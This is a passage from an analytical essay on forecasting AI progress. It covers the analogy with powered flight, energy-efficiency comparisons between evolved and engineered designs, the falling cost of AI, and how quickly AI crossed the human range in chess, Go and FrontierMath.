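watts, where *g* is the strength of gravity. The Wrights' machine flew at about 14 metres per second, and the engine was about 24% of its weight with the pilot aboard. If *K* was about 5, a plausible value for such a machine, the engine had to supply about 115 watts per kilogram. This is close to what it did supply.

Power per kilogram is thus a good candidate for a key variable, a measurable quantity that largely decides when a technology becomes feasible. Engineers treated it as one at the time. The engineer Octave Chanute, introducing Wilbur Wright's lecture *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901), said that most engineers who studied flight had soon decided that the great obstacle was the lack of a light enough engine. He gave the first two weights in this table.

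| Engine | Pounds per horsepower | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Locomotive, about 1886 | 200 | 8 |
| Lightest marine steam engine, about 1886 | 60 | 27 |
| The Wrights' petrol engine, 1903 | 15 | 110 |
| Langley's petrol engine, 1903 | 4 | 410 |

Langley's engine gave nearly four times as much power per kilogram as the Wrights', but his machine still fell into the Potomac River twice. A key variable, in this case power, can be necessary without being enough. In his lecture, Wright divided the problem of flight into wings, power, and balance and steering, and said that the first two were already partly solved. The brothers concentrated on balance and steering.

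The robotics researcher Hans Moravec compared AI to flight early on, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976). He estimated that computers were between a hundred thousand and a million times too slow to match the human nervous system at tasks such as seeing. He thought that, just as "with enough power anything will fly", fast computers would let researchers start with crude, inefficient programs and improve them by experiment.

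John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, disagreed in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He also thought the computers of 1976 might be fast enough if someone knew how to program them. He believed the field lacked ideas more than processing power, although a million times more power might still be part of the shortest route.

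### Kokotajlo's argument

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Kokotajlo developed the comparison through two imaginary debaters. Shorty expects that we will soon have transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Longs expects it to take much longer. Shorty says that brains are giant neural networks, so we can get human-level AI by building giant neural networks. Shorty thinks the key variables are size and training time, and that once developers can train a network as large as a human brain for as long as a human lifetime, they should need only a few more years to work out the details.

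Longs replies that brains differ from artificial networks in many ways. Brains seem to use a different learning rule, they can grow new cells and recover from damage, and cells other than neurons may matter. They also learn from less data, and nobody knows why. Evolution needed billions of generations to produce them.

Kokotajlo compares this debate to a parallel one about flight in the late 1800s. In it, Longs objects that birds flap their wings, regrow feathers and respond to tiny eddies in the air, and that some can soar long distances without flapping, though nobody knows how. Birds do have these features, but engineers could build an aeroplane without reproducing them.

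Longs's mistake, according to Kokotajlo, is to treat the brain's complexity, mystery and efficiency as evidence that AI is hard to build. Suppose that a simple network ten times the size of a brain, trained for ten times as long, would be enough for transformative AI. He argues that human brains would look just as they do now, for these reasons:

- Evolved things are generally complicated and hard to understand, even when a simple design would serve human purposes. When the Wrights flew, people still didn't understand some basic facts about how birds do it.
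- A brain ten times as large would use ten times the energy, make it harder to move around and cause problems at birth. Evolution would favour clever ways to get the same ability from a smaller brain.
- An animal that needed ten times as much experience would have a much longer childhood, with more chances to die. Instincts save time.
- Evolution tests millions of individuals over millions of generations anyway, so it finds elaborate improvements at little extra cost.
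- An animal with a simple, general-purpose brain and no instincts might be clever but fail to reproduce. Much of the brain's complexity may control what we want rather than how well we think.

A complicated brain is evidence that AI is hard only if we would be less likely to have one if AI were easy. Suppose someone starts at 50% that AI is hard, and is certain that the brain would be complicated in that case. If they think a complicated brain is 99% likely even if AI is easy, seeing one raises their 50% only to 50.3%. If they think evolution would have settled for a simpler brain one time in five when AI is easy, it rises to 56%. A strong argument from complexity therefore has to explain why evolution would probably have used the simple design if it worked.

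This reasoning removes an argument against early AI without giving one in favour. Kokotajlo's argument in favour relies on flight and on the idea that more of a key variable makes a problem easier. He means that with more power to spare, many more designs work, so inventors need less insight to find one. He doesn't mean that enlarging a bad design makes it work. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would not have flown even with an engine a hundred times as powerful.

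To illustrate his argument, he imagined a very powerful craft with rotors and a low centre of gravity to keep it stable, but he later acknowledged that a low centre of gravity doesn't have that effect. Extra power would have lifted the craft without balancing it, so its designer would still have needed some of the understanding that the Wrights worked to gain.

### The data on engines and bird muscle

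Kokotajlo says he guessed that power per kilogram was the key variable before he had any data. He then looked up the Wrights' engine and found that it roughly matched bird muscle. He later hired a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect figures for other engines. In those figures, power per kilogram rose over time, and the first powered flight came at about the point where engines caught up with bird muscle. Kokotajlo concluded that insight and experiment decided who invented the aeroplane, but not the decade in which it was invented.

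The data are incomplete because Nanjajjar couldn't find the power or weight of many engines. Many of the steam engine weights include the whole locomotive, and Kokotajlo guesses that the engine may be only half of that weight. The figure for muscle comes from one species of bird, though he thinks that even an error by a factor of two wouldn't change the overall picture.

The power per kilogram that an engine needs for flight also depends on the aircraft's speed, its wings and the engine's share of its weight, so it need not match that of bird muscle. If the Wrights' wings and propellers had been half as good, they would have needed an engine that produced about 230 watts per kilogram. The best figures in the table for 1886 and for the Wrights in 1903 imply that engines were doubling in power per kilogram every eight or nine years. At that rate, the poorer wings and propellers would have delayed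 the Wrights by most of a decade. Insight may therefore have affected the date of powered flight somewhat more than Kokotajlo allows.

### Two conditions for a good objection

The argument doesn't dismiss every difference between brains and machines. Kokotajlo says that someone who points to a property X that brains have and AI lacks should show two things:

1. Transformative AI probably requires X.
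2. Developers won't find a way to provide X fairly soon after they have enough size and training time.

Soaring didn't meet the first condition, because aeroplanes didn't need it. They did need steering, but it didn't meet the second condition, because the Wrights solved it at about the time engines became good enough.

His own example is learning from little data. People need far fewer examples than AI, and a person who learned as slowly as AI would be severely disabled. Pointing this out is not enough, because aeroplanes work even though a bird that used as much energy as one would be in trouble too.

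Kokotajlo then builds a better version of the sceptic's argument. Transformative AI would have to do things like run companies, lead armies and design new chips, where there are few examples to learn from. An AI that learned slowly would make damaging mistakes, and the world might change before it had learned enough. So efficient learning is probably necessary. It also won't come soon, because researchers have failed to achieve it for decades. Larger networks learn from less data, but the trend suggests that they would still fall short of people after growing several hundredfold or more. A search through possible designs might take far too much computing, as evolution's search did. And if researchers can't make small networks learn efficiently, there is no clear reason to expect them to succeed with large ones.

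He called this a good argument but did not accept it. He had not checked all of its claims and suspected that some were false. He also thought someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that flight had to wait for bird-like energy efficiency or for a solution to steering.

### Objections to the flight precedent

One objection is that the right variable is easy to pick in hindsight. Kokotajlo chose power per kilogram before he saw the data, but he already knew that aeroplanes have engines and roughly when they first flew. Views from before 1903 are better evidence. According to *The Coming of the Flying Machine*, Maxim was saying in the early 1890s that inventors needed a motor with at least as much power for its weight as a bird. But Newcomb was waiting for stronger materials, and Wilbur Wright was working on balance. A forecaster in 1900 would have had to choose among power, materials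 and balance without knowing which would matter most, and forecasters of AI now face the same problem.

Moravec's forecasts had mixed success. In 1976 he thought that engineers could close the gap in computing power within ten years and that machines might equal humans in the following decade, but they didn't. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) expected that cheap machines in the 2020s would have enough computing power, which he estimated at about 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Graphics cards for home computers now reach comparable speeds, so the second forecast did well on the hardware, but this hardware alone doesn't make a machine think like a person.

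Flight is also a single case, which might be unusually favourable. Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats all evolved flight separately, while only one living species has built a technological civilisation, so flight may be the easier problem. Kokotajlo himself calls the precedent weak evidence and would like to see a survey of other attempts to build something that already exists in nature. In a wider survey that included stars, fusion power would be a discouraging case.

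Success is easier to recognise in flight than in general intelligence. After the first flights, Orville Wright could report their number, their speed and the duration of the longest in a short telegram. A machine's general intelligence could not be reported so simply, because people disagree about what such a machine would have to do. This disagreement makes it harder to identify key variables for intelligence and to tell when a forecast has come true. The problem is smaller for a specific ability, such as completing a software task of a given length.

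Nobody has built a machine that can do everything a bird can. Aeroplanes don't find their own food, heal, raise young or land on a twig. Flight is therefore a poor precedent for machines that can do everything a person can, but a good one for machines that perform one valuable function of a living thing without copying the rest. Kokotajlo's argument depends mostly on the second kind of machine, since AI could transform the world while remaining worse than people at many things.

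### Size and training since 2021

In January 2021 Kokotajlo wrote that the largest neural network was about one-thousandth the size of a human brain. He was presumably thinking of OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, has a trillion, or about 1/175 of a brain on the same scale. But it uses only 32 billion of them at a time, so it isn't clear which number to compare with a brain. The companies with the most capable models usually don't publish the models' sizes.

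Training has grown much more. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ calculations, and Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, also from July 2025, is about 5 × 10²⁶, some 1,600 times as many. Joe Carlsmith has estimated that 10¹⁵ calculations per second are probably enough to match a brain. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain would perform around

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴

calculations in that time. By this measure, developers passed Shorty's milestone in 2022 with models such as Google's PaLM. By number of parameters, no published model has reached it. Kokotajlo deliberately left "size" and "training time" undefined, so his essay doesn't settle which measure to use.

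Shorty was right that networks would become far more capable as these variables grew. The claim that human-level AI would follow within a few years is harder to judge. If the milestone fell in 2022, more than four years have passed, and none of the six models that Hong tested met Epoch's standard for employees. But the length of software tasks that models can complete is still doubling every few months, so Shorty may turn out to be only slightly early. Besides enlarging their networks, developers have relied heavily since 2024 on rewarding models for solving problems correctly. Shorty could call this one of the details and Longs could call it a new insight, because neither specified how to distinguish the two.

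The objection about data looks weaker now than it did in 2021. Later that year, researchers introduced EfficientZero, a system that matched typical human scores on a set of Atari video games after about two hours of play on each. That success was narrow, and language models still need vastly more text than people do. Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), while a child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13. Such models have nevertheless learned to write software and prove theorems, so those abilities didn't require human-like efficiency. Running a company may still require it, because there are fewer examples to learn from and each mistake does more damage.

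## Comparing what evolution and engineers have built

The research group AI Impacts planned a comparison that would go well beyond flight. AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* lists 32 problems that both evolution and engineers have worked on, including swimming, pumping blood, detecting light and storing energy. For each problem, the group wanted to find out:

- how long engineers took to reach half of evolution's best performance, then to match it and to double it
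- how much energy or mass the first machine to match evolution needed, compared with the organism
- how soon afterwards engineers built a more efficient machine
- how similar the two designs were.

If the answers were similar for hearts, eyes and wings, AI Impacts would expect AI to follow the same pattern. Forecasters would then have a large reference class and some reason to apply it to minds, since every case would involve both evolution and engineers. The plan included no results, but the group did make the comparison for flight.

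### Two animals and ten machines

AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) uses two measures. The first is how far a flier travels on a given amount of energy. The second multiplies that distance by the flier's mass, to account for heavy aircraft moving more weight. The table gives six of the twelve entries, and its last column shows how far each would travel on 1,000 kilojoules, about the energy in a chocolate bar.

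| Flier | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m/J) | Distance on 1,000 kJ |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.065–0.36 | 100,000–600,000 km |
| Wandering albatross | 1.4–3.0 | 240 km |
| Wright Flyer | 0.022–0.061 | 80–180 m |
| Spirit of Butts' Farm (model aeroplane) | 0.086–0.16 | 32 km |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.39–0.83 | 2.1 m |
| Airbus Zephyr S (solar-powered, no pilot) | 111.7 | 1,490 km |

In the 2020 version, AI Impacts found that the albatross scored two to eight times as high on mass times distance as the 747, the best machine it included. In 2022 the group added the Zephyr, which scored about 50 times as high as the albatross, so engineers now appeared to be far ahead. On distance alone, the monarch still scored about 200 times as high as the Zephyr.

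### Counting the Zephyr's energy

The Zephyr's score depends on an odd way of counting energy. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) reaches it in three steps:

1. The aircraft carries 24 kg of batteries that hold 435 watt-hours per kilogram, which comes to about 37,600 kilojoules.
2. It flew 56,000 km, and dividing this by 37,600 kilojoules gives 1,490 metres per kilojoule.
3. Multiplying by its mass of 75 kg gives 111.7 kg·m/J.

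This divides a flight of several weeks by a single battery charge, but the Zephyr gathers energy as it flies. Airbus' *High-altitude flight powered by the sun* explains that the company's solar aircraft use sunlight to run the motors and recharge the battery. Under AI Impacts' method, a Zephyr that stayed up ten times as long would score about ten times as high without using its energy any more efficiently.

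AI Impacts also gives the flight's length as 26 days. According to the U.S. Army's *APNT/Space CFT concludes high altitude experimentation* (2022), it lasted 64 days, and 26 days was roughly the previous record. If the aircraft emptied its battery every night and refilled it every day, it used 64 charges. Its scores then fall to about 23 metres per kilojoule and 1.7 kg·m/J, which is within the albatross's range. If the motors also drew the same amount of energy directly from the panels by day, the latter score falls to about 0.9 kg·m/J.

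Physics gives an independent check. Let *K* again be an aircraft's ratio of lift to drag, reduced this time for losses in the engine as well as the propeller. Flying a mass *m* over a distance *d* takes energy *E* = *m g d* / *K*, so

*m d* / *E* = *K* / *g*.

A score of 111.7 would require a *K* of about 1,100. The best gliders have a lift-to-drag ratio of about 70, before any losses, so the Zephyr can't have flown this efficiently on its own energy. The 747's score implies a *K* between 4 and 8, which is reasonable for an airliner.

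The albatross also gets free energy, from the wind. Fernandez, in *Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight*, counts the food energy the bird uses while flying, about 50 joules per second, but not the energy it gets from the wind. The bird's best score implies a *K* of 29. An albatross glides with a lift-to-drag ratio of a little over 20, and muscles turn at most about a quarter of food energy into work, so without help from the wind it would probably score about 0.5, close to the 747's score.

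AI Impacts states that it left out energy from wind and sun. This omission matters because the share of energy gathered in flight varies widely, from none for the 747 to nearly all for the Zephyr. If we count all the energy, the three are probably within about a factor of two of each other, and neither evolution nor engineering has a clear lead.

A guess in the 2020 version fits this result. AI Impacts noticed that all eleven scores for mass times distance fell within a factor of 100, and suspected that something kept them there, so that more effort wouldn't easily produce much higher performance. The 2022 version drops the guess, and the Zephyr's 111.7 seems to refute it. But the formula supports it, because *K* depends on drag and on losses in engines or muscles, and nobody has found a way to eliminate either.

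### Small samples and the choice of measure

Even with perfect figures, twelve fliers would be a weak basis for comparing evolution with engineering. AI Impacts picked them informally, included some of the aeroplanes "for reasons that are now obscure", and couldn't find data on very small drones. The result also depends on only two of the twelve, the best animal and the best machine. If animals and machines were equally good on the whole and AI Impacts had drawn all twelve at random, the best would still be a machine ten times out of twelve, because ten of the fliers are machines.

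The choice of measure matters even more. The 747 scores about three times as high as the monarch on mass times distance, but the monarch scores more than a hundred million times as high on distance alone. Most of that second gap comes from weight, because a butterfly weighs about half a gram and pushing something so light through the air takes very little energy. That advantage is of no use to an airline with 400 passengers to move, but it might be useful to someone sending a tiny sensor across a continent. None of the fliers was built or bred purely to do well on either measure, as AI Impacts points out, so better scores may be possible on both.

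The figures do suggest an answer to the project's question about how efficient the first successful machines are. The Wright Flyer scored about 0.04, roughly a fifth of the monarch's score and a fiftieth of the albatross's. The P-51 Mustang, a fighter aircraft of the 1940s, scored about twice as high as the monarch. So engineers achieved powered flight decades before they could match even a butterfly's efficiency. The first AI able to do some human job may likewise use far more energy than a person.

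### Christiano's comparison of organs, cameras and chips

Paul Christiano, who has run a non-profit for AI alignment research, made rough estimates for a wider range of problems. He expected human designs to do worse than evolution's and found that they usually did, but by less than he had guessed. He estimates that an artefact typically needs 100 to 1,000 times as much energy or mass as its biological counterpart for the same performance, and that manufacturing adds a further gap of 100 to 10,000 times.

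| Artefact | Measure | Compared with the natural version |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panel | sunlight converted | 10 times better |
| Artificial heart | energy use | 10–100 times worse |
| V100 computer chip | calculations per watt | 10–100 times worse |
| Machines that move | energy use | 100 times worse |
| Chemical energy storage | time to repay the energy invested | 100 times worse |
| Dialysis machine | energy use | 1,000 times worse |
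| Camera sensor | performance for its power | 1,000–10,000 times worse |
| Solar panel | time to repay the energy invested | 10,000 times worse |
| V100 computer chip | energy cost of manufacture | 10,000 times worse |

Many of these figures depend on guesses. For dialysis, Christiano considered a machine that draws 2 to 3 kilowatts for ten hours a week, an average of about 170 watts. He didn't know how much energy kidneys use, so he assumed that their share of the body's energy matches their share of its mass. That gave 0.5 watts, so the machine would use about 340 times as much power as the kidneys. But kidneys use unusually large amounts of energy for their weight, around 7% of the body's resting energy, or about 6 watts, which reduces the ratio to about 30.

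For manufacturing, Christiano often estimated the energy used to make an artefact by converting its price at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. By this method, a solar panel that costs $1 per watt takes about 4,000 days to generate the energy used to make it, which is about 8,000 times the half-day that the fastest-growing water plants take to double. But the price of a panel also covers wages, profits and shipping. Direct estimates of the energy used to make panels put the payback time at around a year, which would reduce the ratio to about 700. Christiano warned that converting prices to energy this way could overstate evolution's advantage by a factor of ten.

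However, the choice of problems may favor engineers. Christiano left out most functions of the liver because people don't understand them well enough to specify what a replacement would have to do, and he noted that this may tend to be true of the hardest things that biology does. He also observed that few people try to build many artificial organs because they would be useless if they were 100 times less efficient than the natural ones. But limiting the list to problems that organisms have solved favors biology, because it leaves out radio and wheeled transport, which no large animal has evolved. Christiano wanted a more representative sample but found it hard to define what it should represent.

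### Brains and chips

The comparison that matters most here is between the brain and a computer chip. Christiano used the V100, a chip that NVIDIA introduced in 2017. He credited it with 50 teraflops, or 50 trillion calculations per second, at 300 watts. He assumed that a brain performs the equivalent of 1,000 teraflops at 20 watts. The brain then gets

(1,000 / 20) / (50 / 300) = 300

times as many calculations from each watt.

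Christiano thought this overstated the brain's advantage by about a factor of ten. The V100 moves more data for each calculation than a brain-like program would need. It also calculates with 16-bit numbers, although 8 bits are probably closer to the brain's precision. The figure of 1,000 teraflops was also the top of his range for the brain, which started at 100. He finally estimated a gap of about a factor of 30, and another factor of ten because people organise computation in ways that are easier to program but less efficient.

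Chips have improved since then. NVIDIA lists its current Rubin chip at 4,000 teraflops with 16-bit numbers, and more at lower precision. A 100-megawatt data centre holds 40,000 of them, so each accounts for 2.5 kilowatts, including its share of the other equipment. NVIDIA's figures are peak speeds, while Christiano's 50 teraflops was about 40% of the V100's peak, so the last column uses the same fraction of Rubin's peak.

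| Precision | Rubin's peak speed (teraflops) | Brain's advantage per watt, at peak | At 40% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 4,000 | 31 | 78 |
| 8 bits | 17,500 | 7 | 18 |
| 4 bits | 35,000 | 3.6 | 9 |

On these assumptions the brain is still ahead, but the uncertainty about the brain is larger than most of the differences in the table. If the brain performs only 100 teraflops, every figure falls by a factor of ten, and the chip is ahead at peak speed with 8-bit numbers.

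The ratio for chips has changed quickly. Christiano's example from 2000, a Celeron processor that performed 500 million calculations per second at 20 watts, was two million times worse than the assumed brain. He thought the real improvement from the Celeron to the V100 was about ten times smaller than the raw numbers imply. The gaps for organs, cameras and chips looked fairly consistent when he compared them, but at least one had been changing rapidly, so it is doubtful that there is a fixed ratio between what evolution and engineers achieve.

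### What an efficiency ratio can tell a forecaster

Ratios like these can help estimate running costs. Suppose a machine does a person's job with the same number of calculations as the brain, but uses 300 times the energy. It would draw 6 kilowatts, and at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity would cost 30 cents an hour. With Rubin at 16 bits and 40% of peak, the electricity would cost about 8 cents an hour. The chips cost more than the electricity, but a gap of 300 wouldn't make such a machine too expensive to run.

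How far extra power can make up for inefficiency depends on the machine. A data centre can draw its power from the grid, while a walking robot that needed 6 kilowatts for its computing would have to carry a very heavy battery or connect to a computer elsewhere. An aeroplane has to lift its own engine, so the timing of powered flight depended heavily on engine power per kilogram.

Comparisons of manufacturing energy are harder to interpret. Christiano estimated that making a brain's tissue takes about 2 kilowatt-hours, while making the twenty V100s that would match its speed takes 1.2 million, if we convert their price into energy. But a newborn brain can't do a job, and running it at 20 watts for 20 years takes another 3,500 kilowatt-hours, not counting the rest of the body or the teachers. Training an AI model is also expensive, but developers can then copy it onto any number of chips.

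In *Biological Anchors*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander discusses an attempt to use Christiano's comparison to forecast when AI would transform the world. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, started from the computation that a human brain performs and estimated how much computation it would take to train a comparable network. To allow for human designs being worse than evolution's, she assumed that a human-level AI would need ten times as much computation as a brain, or 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

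Cotra also compared AI systems with animals of similar computing power, and judged that a program that plays the video game StarCraft was about as impressive as a honeybee. Alexander couldn't see what this meant, since winning games and doing what a bee does are such different achievements. An albatross and a 747 are easier to compare because both fly from one place to another, and we can measure how far each one goes.

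Yudkowsky has pressed a more serious objection, that brains and AI systems may use computation so differently that the amount one needs is a poor guide to the amount the other needs. This objection can't be answered with Christiano's ratios, which compare the resources that two known designs use. Calculations per watt measures only how efficiently a chip does arithmetic. A chip as efficient as a brain would still need a program, just as Langley's excellent engine still needed an aeroplane that could balance. If nobody knows a suitable program, or a way to train one, the ratio doesn't show how far off such a program is.

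### The falling price of AI

The cost of getting a particular result from AI depends on software as well as chips, and it has fallen much faster than the energy used per calculation. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% per quarter, leaving about 8% (0.53⁴) after a year. This 13-fold fall was six times faster than the fall they found in the cost of computing power.

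In one of Roodman and Bye's examples, a model that OpenAI released in January 2025 could score 75% on a PhD-level science test for 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, another model could get the same score for 0.04 cents a question. This 725-fold fall is unusually steep because the cost of getting a given score drops fastest soon after a model first reaches it, at about 75-fold a year. Two years later, the rate is down to 4.7-fold a year. They suggest that the cost drops fastest at first because companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up.

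Other ways of measuring give smaller falls. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls five- to tenfold a year. Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) uses a capability-adjusted price index for the whole range of models on sale, and finds that the price per token fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 59%. Zhu's result and Roodman and Bye's can both be right, because Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model at a given score, while Zhu tracks the general relation between price and capability. Zhu's data don't establish that the quality-adjusted price of a completed task fell, but they include too few of the cheapest models to test Epoch's result.

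The difference affects how long AI will take to become affordable. If a system costs *R* times too much and its price falls by a factor of *F* each year, it will become affordable in ln *R* / ln *F* years.

| Current cost, relative to an affordable one | Falling 13-fold a year | Falling 4.7-fold a year | Falling 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 times | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 6.7 years |
| 300 times | 2.2 years | 3.7 years | 11 years |
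| 1,000 times | 2.7 years | 4.5 years | 14 years |

If one of the faster rates continues, even a system that starts out 1,000 times too expensive would soon be affordable. But one reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that real work also involves retries, checking and a person's approval, whose costs may fall more slowly. Another asked how much of the fall in prices came from companies selling at a loss.

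These waiting times also assume that some AI can already do the job, but Claude Fable 5, for one, made no real progress in Epoch's research test despite thousands of hours of computing. Cheaper computing would let a model try more ideas for the same money, but we can't extrapolate a price until one of those ideas works.

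## What differences among humans say about how hard AI is to improve

Some people expect AI to go from doing hardly any job well to outperforming everyone in a very short time, because human beings differ so little from each other. The argument goes like this:

1. The brains of the least and most able people are almost identical.
2. So only a tiny change in design separates them.
3. On a scale of all possible intelligence, the human range is therefore a thin band.
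4. AI that keeps improving will cross a thin band very quickly.

In a 2008 blog post, Yudkowsky complained that people picture a scale of intelligence with the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. He drew a longer scale on which the two are almost side by side, with mice and chimpanzees below them. If he is right, AI systems will not be mediocre employees for long, and people will have little time to prepare.

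The first step is largely correct, because sexual reproduction keeps the brain's complicated machinery nearly the same in everyone, but the second step is weak.

### Rocket cars with broken fuel tanks

In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), AI Impacts researcher Katja Grace argues that the most able people may just be better copies of the same design. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some can reach several hundred miles per hour and others barely move. The owner is also building a car from scratch that can't yet keep up with the slowest of them. Because the rocket cars are so similar, the owner expects the new car to be racing along soon after it reaches two miles per hour.

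But a slow rocket car may just have a broken fuel tank. A mechanic could repair it in an afternoon because somebody has already done nearly all the work of designing a fast car. Engineers needed about two centuries to get from the first car that could go faster than two miles per hour to the rocket car.

Severe iodine deficiency before birth can cause lasting intellectual disability, which a little iodine in the mother's salt would have prevented. Such a small change matters so much because the rest of the brain's design is already there. An engineer can't learn from this how to improve a machine that works differently.

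Grace adds that a dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one. AI passed the abilities of the dead long ago, but this was no sign that it would soon overtake the living. A reader objected that a dead brain lacks the electrical activity that matters most. Grace agreed and said this was why structural similarity isn't enough.

The same reader asked whether computers might quickly become better copies of a design they already have. Grace thought it would be strange if researchers trying hard to improve AI had a good design but only broken copies of it. Still, easy repairs sometimes remain. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. But this repair worked only because OpenAI had already built a very capable model.

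### Harmful mutations and the spread of ability

Grace also argues that people would differ widely in ability no matter how hard it was to design a better brain. Every generation acquires new mutations, some of which slightly harm the brain. Natural selection removes these only gradually, so everyone carries some.

A simple model shows what determines the spread. Suppose each child acquires an average of *U* new mutations that lower intelligence, and each mutation reduces a person's expected number of children by a fraction *s*. If people carry *n* of them on average, selection removes about *sn* per generation. The average stops changing when *U* = *sn*, so

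*n* = *U*/*s*.

If people inherit the mutations independently, the number varies from person to person with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the average) of √*n*. If each mutation lowers a test score by *a* points, the standard deviation of the scores is

*a*√(*U*/*s*).

For example, let *U* be 0.5, *s* be 1% and *a* be 2 points. People then carry 50 harmful mutations on average, with a standard deviation of about 7, and their scores have a standard deviation of about 14 points, compared with 15 on the IQ scale. These inputs are invented, but the formula has no term for how hard it is to design a better brain, so the spread of scores would be the same whether engineers needed a year or a thousand years to do it.

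Grace allows that the spread would be informative in one case, if the harm from a typical mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly more intelligent person. Other causes of human differences could also be informative. If people differed in intelligence mainly because of brain size, for instance, developers might hope to get the same gains by enlarging their networks. But brain volume accounts for only about 6% of the variation in people's test scores.

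### Possibility and speed

Another reader suggested that an argument like the one about similar brains shows that minds far more able than ours are physically possible, but accepted that this doesn't immediately imply anything about how suddenly such minds will appear. Grace also thought AI far beyond human abilities was likely, but didn't see how the argument supported this.

The mutation model shows one way a mind could be more able than any living person's without any new design. In the example, someone with no harmful mutations would score 100 points above average, while even the luckiest of eight billion people would probably carry about 12 and so score 24 points lower. This assumes that the effects of mutations still add up at such extremes, which nobody knows, and even if they do, the model wouldn't help anyone write a better program.

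The reader had another reason to expect fast progress. Chimpanzees seemed close to humans in recognising abstract patterns, and the reader doubted that evolution had strongly favoured intelligence during most of the history of mammals. An AI that could see as well as a mammal might therefore be most of the way to superhuman ability. This argument compares different designs, so the rocket car example doesn't rebut it. Grace replied that even if chimpanzees are close to the least able humans, getting from there to Einstein could take a while if the human range is wide. She knew of only about five cases in any field where 15 or more years' worth of progress had happened suddenly.

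### Crossing the human range in games

The conclusion can be tested separately from the argument by measuring how long AI has taken to get from the bottom of the human range to the top. AI Impacts did this for several tasks.

| Task | Part of the human range | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner to superhuman | about 49 years |
| Draughts | beginner to superhuman | over 30 years |
| Go | beginner to superhuman | over 30 years |
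| StarCraft | beginner to high professional | about 21 years |
| Recognising ImageNet photographs | untrained to trained person | 3 years |

Chess has the most detailed record of differences in human skill. Under the Elo system, a player rated *D* points above an opponent should score 10^(*D*/400) times as many game points. Beginners are rated around 800, and the highest human rating is 2882. In theory, a player with that top rating would therefore score about 160,000 game points for each one a beginner scored.

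AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the first program at beginner level in 1957. In 2006, 49 years later, a program called Rybka reached a rating of 2902, above any human's, which is an average gain of about 43 points a year. By July 2020 the best program had reached 3558, a gain of about 47 points a year since 2006. Programs therefore improved at about the same average rate within the human range as above it. The starting figure comes from a book that doesn't give its source, and ratings of computers and people aren't strictly comparable, but an error of a few hundred points wouldn't mean that programs crossed the human range suddenly.

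However, the argument is about differences between brains, and practice explains much of the difference between a beginner and a champion. A fairer test would compare people who had all trained hard. Professional chess starts at a rating of about 2200, and getting from there to 2882 at 43 points a year would take 16 years.

In Go, programs crossed the top of the human range much faster. AlphaGo beat the European champion, a low-ranked professional, in October 2015 and the world's top-ranked player in May 2017. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that programs had passed beginners by 1987, though the early data are poor because programs seldom played in tournaments. The crossing therefore took more than 30 years measured from beginner level, but less than two measured from the level of a low-ranked professional.

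### FrontierMath Tier 4

AI has recently improved much faster in mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. Each problem has a definite answer that a computer can check. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days.

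When FrontierMath Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was 6.25%, or three of the 48 private problems, according to Manifold's prediction market question *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports 13% for GPT-5 Pro later that year, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro, released in early 2026. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems in a revised set, or 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%.

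Part of the increase comes from changes to the test. In November 2025 Epoch let models use ten times as much text to work on each problem. The revision in June 2026 corrected errors in 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7 others that had errors, so earlier models may have lost points for correct answers. But even if we leave out all 19, the three problems solved at launch would be at most about 10% of the rest.

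OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems. This doesn't seem to explain its models' success, because GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch withheld.

Most people would score zero on Tier 4, as would many mathematicians working outside their own branch, so the test covers only the top of the human range. AI crossed that part in 14 months, but the wider range took longer. In 2020 GPT-3 usually multiplied two-digit numbers incorrectly, and language models took about six years to get from there to research problems, still far less than the 49 years chess programs took.

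A rapid rise in benchmark scores can also exaggerate how much AI has improved. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that a benchmark can show that one model is better than another but not how much better. If all the problems in a test are about equally hard, a small gain in ability can take a model from solving almost none to solving almost all.

### METR's time horizons

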